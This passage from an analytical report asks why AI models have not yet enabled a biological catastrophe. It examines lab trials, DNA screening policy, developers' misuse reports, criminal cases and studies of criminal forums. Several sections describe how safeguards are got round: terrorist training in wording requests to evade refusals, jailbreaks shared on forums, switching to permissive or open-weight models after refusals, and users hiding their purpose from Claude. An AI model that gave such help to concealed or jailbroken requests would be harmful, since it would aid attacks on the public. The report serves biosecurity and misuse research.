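Most of these people had teachers, though, and Olvera's argument is about people who don't. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone else and failing repeatedly under supervision. She writes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to pipette properly. Contamination is worse, because a single stray bacterium can take over a culture within hours, and someone in an improvised laboratory might take weeks to find out why their cultures kept dying, if they ever did. In her view these difficulties compound, since making a biological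 agent takes many steps and each requires dozens of small judgements. She cites the failed anthrax attack by Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained specialists.

The 2025 trial offers some support to both sides. So few people met the pipetting standard at first that on the second day the researchers relaxed the requirement for moving on to other tasks. By the end of eight weeks without a teacher, about 80% had met the original standard. That is much closer to Jia and colleagues' estimate of "weeks" than to years of apprenticeship. The low success rates in cloning and virus production support Olvera's view, although the reanalysis suggests that many of the cloning failures came from poor planning.

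They differ on which skills an attack requires. If basic technique is enough, a barrier that most novices overcome in two months is weak, and a model that plans well could remove much of what remains. If attackers must also diagnose unfamiliar failures, they need skills that Jia and colleagues themselves say take years to develop. The trial cannot settle this because no participant had to make anything dangerous.

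Olvera does not expect the barrier to last forever either. She thinks automated equipment can replace some of this judgement, and that AI could give feedback on live video of someone's work. For now, she says, such systems are found in well-funded laboratories and need experts to set them up for each new job.

### A trial that could decide

To separate the not-yet and bottleneck explanations, researchers would have to repeat the 2025 trial with current models, keeping the same tasks, time limit and rules. One group would have only the internet, another the best models without classifiers, and a third the models of mid-2025, if their developers still make them available. Without the third group, any improvement could come from people having become better at using AI in general.

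The most useful addition would be a group of novices with no AI but with a correct protocol written by experts. If this group also failed, a lack of good advice would not explain the failure, and better models would not help novices much unless the advice came with feedback on what they were doing. If this group succeeded and the group with AI did not, the models' advice would still be inadequate.

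Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. That would solve the problem with the 41% figure, because everyone would try the hands-on step with a workable plan, not just those who had found one themselves.

The trial should also include people with laboratory experience, such as doctoral students in biology. Both of these laboratory trials recruited only novices, whose lack of skill may hide how much a model could help skilled users. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, uplift may depend on what users already know, and experts from neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. If experienced people gained a lot and novices gained nothing, basic skill would be a bottleneck only for people who had never trained.

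A trial's size also limits the gains it can detect. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that a gain of 15 percentage points would be an example of larger uplift. Starting from the 2025 success rate of 6.6%, a trial with about 75 people per group would detect that gain about four times in five. Detecting a doubling to 13.2% would take about 250 people per group.

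If the gap between current models and the internet were clearly larger than in 2025, that would support the not-yet explanation. A small gap would support the bottleneck explanation only if the transcripts showed that the models' advice was correct.

Such a trial is affordable. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and Righetti says skilled staff were harder to find than money, since a team of four worked on it for more than a year. The bigger problem is that trials are slow. Developers released four new leading models while this one was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months. Active Site says it intends to repeat the work and could extend it to doctoral students.

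### Controls on materials

All of these trials supply the laboratory and its contents, so they can't test whether an attacker could buy what they need. Physical controls might stop even someone with excellent skills, and from outside this would look like a skill bottleneck. But a skill bottleneck weakens as people practise or get better advice, while physical controls weaken or strengthen when governments and suppliers change the rules.

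Checks on synthetic DNA are the main example. A company that makes DNA to order compares the sequence with known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus. By the mid-2000s private organisations had written screening software for companies to use voluntarily. Gammack, whose own company screens its orders, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening still depends largely on trust, and that suppliers who skip the checks may win the business. He also warns that AI can redesign dangerous sequences so that they no longer resemble the known ones.

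According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, the 2024 framework made buying from suppliers that screen orders a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. In May 2025 an executive order required agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027.

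The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes new rules for researchers with federal life-science funding. These researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more units of DNA with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check who their customers are, and report suspicious orders. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

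The rules do not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, which is a serious gap if the worry is a lone attacker. Suppliers with customers inside and outside the rules may well screen everyone, but they don't have to. 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026) quotes two experts' views. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but considers some key terms vague, while Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the rules leave out machines already in use and apply only within the United States. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful about other countries, because foreign suppliers who want to sell to American researchers may adopt the same checks.

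The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have also asked Congress in an open letter to require screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Two bipartisan bills are before Congress.

The new rules cannot explain the absence of a catastrophe up to December 2026, because they have barely begun to apply. Voluntary screening might explain part of it, but only if people with a workable plan tried to buy dangerous DNA and suppliers turned them away. Once the policy is in force, verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Most of these orders will presumably come from legitimate scientists, but counting the rest would show how often would-be attackers get as far as placing an order.

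## Counting the people who try

If hardly anyone wants to cause mass casualties, police and AI companies should find hardly anyone trying. If safeguards are preventing catastrophes, many people must be running into those safeguards, and some of those people should leave evidence. Both explanations predict years without a catastrophe, so the number of attempts is the best way to choose between them.

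The less likely each attempt is to succeed, the more attempts there must be for the safeguard explanation to be right. Suppose safeguards prevent one catastrophe a year. If one in 100 people would succeed with a model's help, about 100 people a year must be seriously seeking that help. If one in 1,000 would succeed, about 1,000 must be seeking it. Ten people would be enough only if one in ten would succeed. That rate is hard to believe for novices, since only 6% of those in the 2025 laboratory trial finished tasks that were in several ways easier than an attack.

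Evidence of attempts can come from developers' records of use they blocked or banned, from criminal cases, and from statements by terrorist groups and their former members.

### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its cases concern biology. As far as Anthropic knows, no company of any kind had previously published evidence that people might be using its product to develop biological weapons.

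| Research | Who was using Claude | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | A platform serving dozens of life scientists | Blocked the request |
| Adapting highly lethal bird flu to mammals | One researcher, over several weeks and thousands of messages | Blocked the riskiest work on stronger models, so the researcher used weak ones |
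| Grant application on how the smallpox family of viruses disables immune defences | One customer of a reseller with more than a dozen customers | Let Claude Opus 5 draft it in about an hour |
| Atlas of venom molecules, with a system to optimise them | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Mostly let it through |
| Computer redesign of toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Mostly let it through |

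Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries. All of the work could serve medicine, and the venom project's stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants.

Some of the suspicious signs have innocent explanations. These users hid their locations, but anyone in their countries who wants to use Claude has to do that, because Anthropic doesn't offer it there. Other signs are harder to explain away. The chikungunya application made the researchers look like civilians but placed the work at a military research institute. The scientist redesigning toxins told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports.

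Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that people do not announce, like comic-book villains, that they want a weapon to kill everybody. The newspaper calls the cases potential plots, but Anthropic concludes more mildly that scientists linked to hostile states routinely get round its access controls and that the cases are not evidence of an imminent attack.

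Anthropic gives no total for accounts banned over biology. It reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June (Anthropic, 2026), but that figure covers every kind of violation, including use from countries it does not serve. It did analyse 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking over a year. The closest thing to a count in biology is a search through 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, which found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

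The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people. The reseller in the smallpox-family case served more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account. In another case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small team in Russia that was building software for attack drones, and the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

These cases are weak evidence about the low-demand explanation, which concerns people who want to cause mass casualties. A government scientist with a laboratory and a grant may not want that, and also needs a chatbot far less than Amodei's untrained loner does.

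These cases are better evidence about safeguards. Anthropic estimates that the bird flu researcher got mostly clerical help, because its classifiers had pushed the work onto Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. But the chikungunya platform's developer responded to refusals by sending sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days and the research continued. The chikungunya case is a documented example of users switching models after a refusal, the behaviour the open-weight test depends on. However, it involved professional software developers with paying customers, so it may be weak evidence of how often a lone attacker would switch.

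### Hundreds of questions to ChatGPT

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons since the summer of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high-school students could follow. Mediafax's *WSJ* adds that one user asked about altering the measles virus to defeat the vaccine, and another asked about ricin and mentioned killing their parents.

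OpenAI banned the accounts but did not alert the authorities. It told the newspaper that it contacts the police when it identifies an imminent and credible risk, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. Users had made similar requests to Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

Unlike the scientists in Anthropic's report, some of these people resemble would-be attackers. But Mediafax says it was unclear whether the requests came from people trying to make weapons or from people testing what the chatbots would do. Many testers send such requests. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) describes how Government Accountability Office investigators posed as ordinary users and got four chatbots to help them plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the power grid. The investigators' conversations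 would look like attempts at terrorism in a company's records, and so would the prompts that Tech Against Terrorism used in its tests.

A rough calculation shows why the share of sincere requests matters. Suppose "hundreds" means 300 in a year and, for illustration, that 30 were sincere. For safeguards on ChatGPT to be preventing one catastrophe a year, each of the 30 would need a one in 30 chance of success with the model's help. If all 300 were sincere, a one in 300 chance would be enough. If only three were, each would need a one in three chance, which would make the safeguard explanation much less plausible. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which of these numbers is closest, and OpenAI may not know either.

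The people who received guides are a small test, because safeguards failed to stop them and no known attack followed. The test is weak, since even if five of them were sincere and each had a one in 30 chance of succeeding, there would be an 84% chance that none did.

The public learned of these requests from a newspaper's sources. OpenAI's own threat reports have focused on other kinds of misuse. OpenAI (2025) said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including ones involved in scams, hacking, covert influence campaigns and repression by authoritarian governments. It found that these groups used AI to speed up old methods and gained no new offensive abilities from it. Google's Gemini also received requests about biological weapons, but Google had published nothing comparable by September 2026 if Anthropic is right that it was the first to publish such evidence.

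Each company therefore decides for itself what counts as an attempt. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objects in ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) that companies are making value judgements for all of society without democratic oversight. He was talking about which uses to allow, but companies rely on the same judgements when they decide what to count.

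### What prosecutors allege

Criminal cases are better evidence of intent than chat logs, because investigators can also look at what a suspect bought, built and did. But they are slow, and most of those from 2025 and 2026 rest on allegations.

The best-known case is the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which two people died and about six were injured. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, with murder and attempted murder. A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Broadband Breakfast's *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year* (2026) reports his claim that ChatGPT told Ikner when and where on campus he would find the most people, and may have advised him on ammunition. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that after the shooting it found an account believed to be the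 suspect's and gave the information to the police. When Uthmeier made his claim, no court had ruled on what ChatGPT contributed.

Uthmeier soon added a double murder to the investigation. According to *OpenAI faces criminal investigation after murder suspect asked ChatGPT* (Thubron, 2026), prosecutors allege that the suspect asked what would happen to a body in a dumpster and whether he could keep a gun at home without a licence. That is using a chatbot as a search engine, and counting it as AI help with a weapon would stretch the term.

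The California wildfire of January 2025 is harder to classify. According to a study described in The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025), the man accused of starting it had used ChatGPT to plan the arson. The fire killed 12 people and destroyed 6,800 buildings. If he started it deliberately, it was an attack with damage on the scale of a catastrophe, but the definition also requires that AI made the attack possible or much worse. Anyone can light a fire without advice, and wind and dry vegetation determine how far it spreads.

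The same study cites a man who told a chatbot that he meant to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot encouraged him but gave him no technical help. Police arrested him at Windsor Castle carrying a crossbow in December 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and he was later convicted of treason.

In October 2026, a federal grand jury indicted Brandon Baxter, of East Cleveland, Ohio, on charges of possessing the poison ricin (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). A court had already convicted him over a 2012 plot to blow up a bridge (Salley, 2026, *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges*). Neither of the new charges depends on how he learned about ricin. A prosecutor can therefore win a case like this without establishing whether the defendant used a chatbot, and someone counting AI-assisted attempts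 from court records would miss the case if he had used one.

In the Lahore case, the tip from Anthropic and the FBI led to an arrest before anyone was hurt. The safeguard explanation predicts this outcome, though the alleged plot was an ordinary bombing. None of these suspects is known to have asked a model for help with a weapon that could kill thousands.

### What terrorist groups do with AI

Terrorist groups produce a different kind of record, because they recruit and train in public or semi-public, and members leave. According to Fortune (2025), US lawmakers heard that year that the Islamic State and al-Qaeda had held workshops to teach supporters to use AI. The Islamic State's Khorasan branch has also encouraged readers of its English-language magazine to use AI tools.

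Antonia Juelich's research on Boko Haram, based on 57 interviews with the 27 former members, gives the most detail. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, both factions have set up AI units and use six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek, for tasks that range from planning attacks to maintaining weapons. The Islamic State has reportedly taught people since 2023 how to word requests and get past refusals, and has trained Boko Haram commanders to do so.

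If those accounts are accurate, an organised group has known about safeguards for years and treats them as a problem to solve. That counts against the idea that fear of refusal keeps such people from asking. It also means that ignorance of what chatbots can do doesn't explain the group's conventional use of AI. But former members have reasons to exaggerate or play down their own part, and interviews with 27 people can't establish how much difference AI made on the battlefield.

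Broekaert and Clarke, who study terrorism and technology, report that extremists have already used AI for purposes including propaganda, the radicalisation of lone attackers and operational planning. Propaganda needs no laboratory and carries little risk, so a rise in it is almost no evidence that more people want to commit mass killings.

### How rare such attacks were before chatbots

The number of attempts since 2022 is hard to interpret without knowing how many there were before. For biological weapons, we can start with Righetti's count of public ricin incidents in the United States, about 0.3 a year. Successful attacks are much rarer, and nobody has carried out a deadlier biological attack in the country in the 25 years since the anthrax letters.

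After 25 years without such an attack, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.12 attacks a year, or about one every eight years. If the true rate were one every 25 years, the probability of four years without an attack would be 85%. If AI had doubled that rate in November 2022, the probability would still be 73%. So the absence of attacks since ChatGPT's release is about what one would expect without chatbots, but it is also consistent with a doubling of the risk.

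Chemical attacks show the same gap between trying and succeeding. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin killed far fewer people than it might have. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical and biological research in the 1990s and early 2000s and developed some chemical devices that may have been workable, but it has never shown a serious ability to use them in an attack.

These figures fit low demand and bottlenecks about equally well. Al-Qaeda wanted the weapons, spent money on them and failed, which favours the bottleneck explanation for that group. The people in the ricin cases had a toxin or were trying to make one, but most threatened only a few victims, which suggests that even those who turn to biology seldom aim to harm thousands.

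### Cheap tools and rare exceptions

Some terrorism researchers think the danger of AI-enabled mass killing is overstated, and they base this on how terrorists choose tools. They argue that a technology appeals to terrorists if it is useful, easy to get and use, and has the effect they want on their audience. Chatbots are easy to get and make it quicker to produce propaganda and research targets, but terrorists could already do both. The researchers find plenty of scenarios involving new kinds of weapon, but little evidence that anyone has gone from a prompt to a working device.

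Terrorists took up newspapers, television and social media early, because terrorism is partly a way of sending a message, but they have been conservative about weapons. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA set off bombs with a cheap Swiss timer made to remind motorists when their parking was about to expire. More recent attackers have used knives and vehicles. Officials have warned for years about destructive cyberattacks by terrorists, but nobody has yet confidently attributed one to a terrorist organisation.

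The researchers also worry that overstating the danger does harm. Security agencies have limited time and money, and the fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction was one of the main justifications for invading Iraq in 2003.

The obvious reply, which Amodei makes, is that only one person has to want a catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 violent extremists have access to a good model, and 999 prefer a knife, a car or a bomb. The generalisation that terrorists prefer simple weapons would be right about nearly all of them, but one person would still be trying to start an epidemic. Aum Shinrikyo was that kind of exception, choosing an expensive, unreliable and complicated weapon when it could have used explosives.

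If terrorists choose weapons that are cheap and reliable, they have had reason to avoid biological weapons, which have been neither. But if a model made a biological weapon much easier to produce, the same reasoning would predict more interest in it, and past restraint would be a poor guide. The argument from preference would then depend on the bottleneck explanation, because terrorists would go on avoiding such weapons only if the weapons stayed difficult to produce. Groups that want territory or popular support may still avoid them even if they became easier to produce, since an epidemic would kill their own people too.

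### Conventional attacks as a test

Tech Against Terrorism's count of more than 30 cases, the eleven plots in Europe and North America and the accounts from Boko Haram show that some violent people do ask chatbots for help with conventional attacks. Violent people's distrust of chatbots, or failure to think of using them, therefore doesn't explain the absence of a catastrophe, and s in the earlier formula is not close to zero.

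People also ask for help with much more ambitious weapons. Anthropic's report includes six cases of work on conventional weapons, three from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen. Most look like ordinary arms development by engineers who had official customers or hoped to get them. In the Yemeni case, a cell used several copies of Claude as a software team for a guided rocket and two missile programmes, one with a target range of more than 2,000 km. Anthropic blocked many of the cell's requests but not all, because the members hid what the software was for. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

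The members of that cell had hardware, expertise and months of AI help, yet their first test still seems to have failed. But they did reach a launch, and failed tests are a normal part of developing a rocket. The case mildly supports a physical bottleneck and is fairly strong evidence that safeguards can fail when users conceal their purpose.

If violent people use AI and often get answers, something else must explain why none of them has used it to kill thousands. They may not want to kill that many people. They may have asked about biological weapons and been refused, since developers restrict answers about biology more tightly than answers about explosives. Or they may have got an answer and been unable to use it.

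Transcripts could help to separate these explanations. Investigators have seized devices and chat logs in many of the 30 or more cases, and they could check whether any of the attackers had first asked about a biological or chemical weapon. If several had asked, been refused and used a knife instead, that would be good evidence for the safeguard explanation. If nobody had asked, that would be only weak evidence for low demand. By the rule of three, none in 30 is still consistent with up to one in ten attackers who use AI having an interest in such weapons.

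The number of AI-assisted attacks will probably rise whichever explanation is correct, because attackers, like everyone else, are using chatbots more. A better measure would be the proportion of attackers who try to do something they could not have done without AI.

### Attempts that nobody counts

Every count so far is incomplete because developers can't see how people use downloaded models and fail to detect some attempts on their own services, particularly those by careful users. Anthropic observes that someone who openly states a malicious purpose is often not very sophisticated, so the people who are easiest to catch are also the least likely to succeed.

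Companies then decide what to pass on. US law does not generally require them to report a user who asks how to make a biological weapon, so OpenAI could ban such accounts without telling anyone. Fortune reports that Senator Mark Warner wants to make it easier for developers to share information about how extremists, criminals and spies use their products. In November 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require homeland security officials to assess such groups' use of AI every year. The resulting estimates would be public or semi-public, but officials would still depend on what companies and police tell them.

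Statisticians can estimate how many cases are on no list by measuring the overlap between two independent lists, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI companies flagged 200 sincere would-be attackers in a year, police found 20 by other means, and four people were on both lists. The companies would have flagged one in five of the people police found. If they flagged the same share of all would-be attackers, the total would be about 1,000. If 16 people were on both lists, the total would be about 250.

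The method works only if companies share their lists and the lists are independent. When a developer's tip leads to an arrest, as in Lahore, the same person appears on both lists, which makes the estimated total too low. Someone who works alone on a downloaded model and never talks about it will be on neither list, no matter how many years the counting continues.

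## Criminal forums

People who make money from fraud and hacking use forums, some open to anyone and some by invitation only, to sell tools and stolen data, ask for help and complain when something doesn't work. Researchers can learn from these posts what offenders think of AI without relying on what developers choose to disclose. The posts also cover open-weight models, whose use developers can't see.

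Buyers' complaints are probably the most trustworthy evidence from these forums. Sellers of criminal chatbots have an incentive to exaggerate what their products can do, but a buyer who complains of getting useless code has little to gain by lying.

If forum users complain that models refuse their requests, that would point to safeguards. If they get good answers but their plans still fail, that would point to bottlenecks. If the not-yet explanation is right, complaints about poor answers should give way to serious use as models improve. The low-demand explanation is about mass killing, so it predicts little about what criminals seeking money will write.

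### The Cambridge study

The largest study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), uses the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. The researchers searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "machine learning", and kept every matching thread begun in November 2022 or later. This gave them 97,895 threads, up to 10 December 2025.

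The researchers could not read every thread closely, so they took three samples. They chose 300 threads at random, spread across forums and dates, and another 300 spread across topics that a statistical model had identified. The third sample was 2,603 threads that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, had marked as being about "vibe coding", which means telling a chatbot in plain language what software to write. Two people analysed these threads, and one of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

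About four in five of the threads that gpt-oss picked were relevant, but it nearly always put them in the wrong category. Hughes and colleagues say that without the random threads, its selection would have been wholly misleading, because it was full of long discussions of vibe coding and missed other uses that were far more common.

They found that AI had made the most difference in schemes that were already automated, such as social media bots, some romance scams, and junk websites that earn advertising money through search rankings. Each site or fake profile earns very little, so operators want to produce more of them cheaply. Even so, people described a lot of manual editing and careful timing to keep the platforms from noticing.

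AI had done much less for hacking. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware. Experienced programmers saved time on routine code, often in their legitimate jobs. Novices benefited little, partly because the ready-made scripts already on the forums are easier to use. Several posters said that someone who can't program won't know which part of the chatbot's code is broken or how to ask for a fix. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the same point about biology.

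The novices' failure up to 2025 fits the not-yet explanation about as well as the bottleneck explanation. Coding has no laboratory step, and although the novices could not judge and correct what the model gave them, a model that made fewer mistakes would need less correcting.

Later posts help to separate the two explanations. Hughes and colleagues extended their collection to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read a new sample of 575. From January 2026, forum members took up Claude for coding on a large scale, as the software industry was doing. Interest had turned into use once the models were good enough, as the not-yet explanation predicts. But newcomers still complained that they needed real expertise to get anything useful. Others said they had finished a piece of software with AI's help but couldn't make money from it. Finding customers had replaced writing code as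 their bottleneck, but we can learn little about laboratories from an economic bottleneck.

### Did safeguards hold them back?

Hughes and colleagues, who are generally sceptical of AI companies' claims, were surprised to find good evidence that safeguards work. At first, forum members shared jailbreaks with some success. After late 2024 they complained that new ones were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working, but found them slower and much less capable. By 2026 the jailbreaks shared for mainstream models had become elaborate.

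It is hard to build a business that must produce thousands of cheap items a month on jailbreaks that last only a few days. The researchers think this has kept some kinds of abuse from growing to a profitable scale. They also say that safeguards cannot deter motivated attackers. This limits what the finding implies about a misuse catastrophe, because someone planning a single attack might need a jailbreak for only a few days, or might be patient enough to find a new one each week.

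The study also found that crowded markets limit harm. As more people fill the web with AI-written pages, each page earns less. Some romance scammers believed they were losing victims to chatbots because lonely people could now talk to a machine instead, and others thought the public had become warier. A crowded market would not restrain someone who wants to kill, because that person isn't competing for customers.

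### Fraud on Dread

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied one site, Dread, a Reddit-like forum reachable only through the anonymity network Tor. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities, dating from February 2018 to January 2026. They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud and searched for 32 AI-related expressions.

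| Stage | What members discuss | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and infrastructure | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card details | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Using the methods against banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
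| Extraction | Laundering the proceeds | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

Only 8 of the 1,102 mentions came from the last two stages, where money changes hands. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI has spread through the communities where people learn and share knowledge but has barely reached those where they carry out the fraud.

The last two communities account for only 8 of the 1,102 mentions of AI partly because they are small, with under 5% of all posts and comments. If their members had mentioned AI as often as members of the other communities, excluding hacking, there would have been about 25 mentions. Eight is still clearly fewer, at about a third of that number.

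The search also missed some talk of AI. The published list of terms does not include the word "AI" on its own, so a post saying "I used AI to write it" would not count. The list also omits DeepSeek, which is popular on criminal forums. In addition, the researchers assigned posts to stages based on the community where they appeared, which may not match the stage at which the poster used AI. For example, a fraudster who used a chatbot to write messages to victims might describe this in the general fraud community, which the researchers assigned to the technique stage.

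Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that new tools reach the later stages of fraud after a long delay. They base this on the first mentions of AI, which came 18 months after ChatGPT's release in the execution community and 27 months after it in the extraction community, though each figure depends on the date of a single post or comment. They say their data can't show whether AI is of little use for these stages, hasn't arrived yet, or is used by people who keep quiet about it. In this report's terms, the first two are a bottleneck explanation and a not-yet explanation for fraud.

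### Where the two studies differ

Both studies found a lot of talk about AI and little sign that it had transformed crime. They seem to disagree about fraud, where Hughes and colleagues saw the most adoption and Sundriyal and colleagues saw almost no use of AI in carrying it out. Much of the difference comes from the kinds of fraud involved. The Cambridge forums include people who run spam websites and fake romantic profiles, and who need large amounts of passable text and pictures. The last two Dread communities are about bank accounts and laundering, for which a chatbot is less useful.

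The studies also used different methods. Hughes and colleagues read what people wrote, while the Dread researchers mostly counted words, so a joke about ChatGPT counted the same as an account of using it. A low count can even mean that criminals are using AI successfully. Discussion of AI-written articles on the Cambridge forums peaked early and then declined steadily, which Hughes and colleagues think happened because the techniques had started to work and people no longer needed to ask about them. That explanation is unlikely to apply to Dread's last two communities, whose members had never discussed AI much.

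### The market in unrestricted models

From 2023, sellers advertised chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT as unrestricted models built for crime. The safeguard explanation predicts demand for these, and there was some. But according to Hughes and colleagues, most of the discussion was requests for free access or speculation about what the tools might do, and hardly anyone reported using one successfully. This discussion has declined since early 2024. People who claimed to have developed one of the best-known products said it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak.

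Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, found much the same on 21 forums between January and July 2025. Of the 163 conversations they read, 50 mentioned criminal AI products. Forum members named 27 such products, 21 of them only once or twice. Experienced members dismissed many of the products as scams or as renamed, jailbroken versions of ordinary models. Mainstream products came up in 61 conversations, with ChatGPT in 32, DeepSeek in 17 and Claude in 12.

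Trade in access to those mainstream products was more active. One seller offered accounts for $80 each that came with a Google subscription normally priced at $250 a month. By 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw so much demand for Claude that scammers had started selling fake access to it.

The trade in criminal tools that work looks quite different from the trade in unrestricted AI models. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) describes the sale of crypters, which disguise malicious software from antivirus programs, on the Russian-language forum exploit.in. Sellers update their crypters, sometimes daily, because antivirus companies keep learning to detect them. Buyers can choose between cheap automated services and expensive custom work, and the forum uses escrow, guarantors and security deposits to discourage cheating. Forum members also discuss AI, so they had the means to build a serious market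 in unrestricted models if enough people had found one worth paying for.

Criminal forums may have few listings related to unrestricted models partly because such models are free elsewhere. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 models without effective safeguards on Hugging Face, some with over a million downloads. It found only 32 listings related to such models on three criminal forums, including instructions from experienced members on building a substitute for WormGPT.

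The download figures are a poor measure of criminal demand. The most popular model on the list, with more than 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that researchers and companies use for many purposes. Much of the use of unrestricted models that Lin and colleagues could identify was erotic role-play. One such service reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

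The thin criminal market for unrestricted models is only weak evidence against the safeguard explanation. Most of the code a criminal business needs looks innocent, such as a script that sorts emails, and ChatGPT will write it without a jailbreak. Fraudsters can therefore do without an unrestricted model, whereas someone asking how to enhance a pathogen could not. The unrestricted models on offer were also weak, and people might have paid for one as good as Claude if anyone had been selling it.

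Prices might be a better measure than the number of adverts. Hughes and colleagues quote a seller who in 2023 charged a dollar a picture for fake nude images of any woman. They suggest that tracking the price of such services over time would show how well safeguards are working. The price should rise if safeguards get stronger and collapse if a capable model without safeguards becomes freely available. No published study has yet done this for text models.

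Some forum members also worry that their questions are being monitored. In the conversations that Dupont and colleagues studied, people generally agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police. One told others to "always think that you have been summoned to the police station" whenever they open a chat. This is direct evidence that monitoring affects how offenders use AI, but the usual advice was to disguise questions rather than stop asking them. Concern about security made up only 3.2% of the themes the researchers recorded.

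### How far to trust forum posts

The Cambridge collection comes from forums that anyone can join, where few of the most capable criminals are likely to discuss their work. Almost half of the conversations that Dupont and colleagues studied came from XSS and exploit.in, which they describe as elite forums that admit members by invitation or after strict vetting, and they still concluded that AI use was at the stage of experimental curiosity. But their evidence ends in July 2025, before the shift of 2026. Hackers who work for governments, some of whom have already used AI in intrusions, have no need to post on any forum.

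People also have reason to hide a method that works, since it earns less once everybody copies it. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had given anyone a large advantage, someone would have tried to sell it, because forum members sell almost everything else. This is a good argument about tools that many people could buy, but it is weaker for a technique that is profitable only while few people use it. Their findings on saturation show how quickly such techniques lose their value.

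Police and security companies run undercover accounts on criminal forums and have to post regularly to look genuine. Dupont and colleagues can't say how many of the messages they read came from such accounts. Since 2023, members have also used chatbots to write posts that build up their reputations, which annoys other members. Forum posts may therefore become less reliable evidence about AI as AI writes more of them.

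Even if none of the 300 random Cambridge threads contained a credible account of AI finding a new software flaw, by the rule of three up to 1% of all the threads, or nearly 1,000 of the 97,895, could still contain one. If the other 20,000 discussions were a fair sample and also contained none, the limit would drop to about 15 threads. But one person read most of those 20,000 and could have missed a brief or coded reference.

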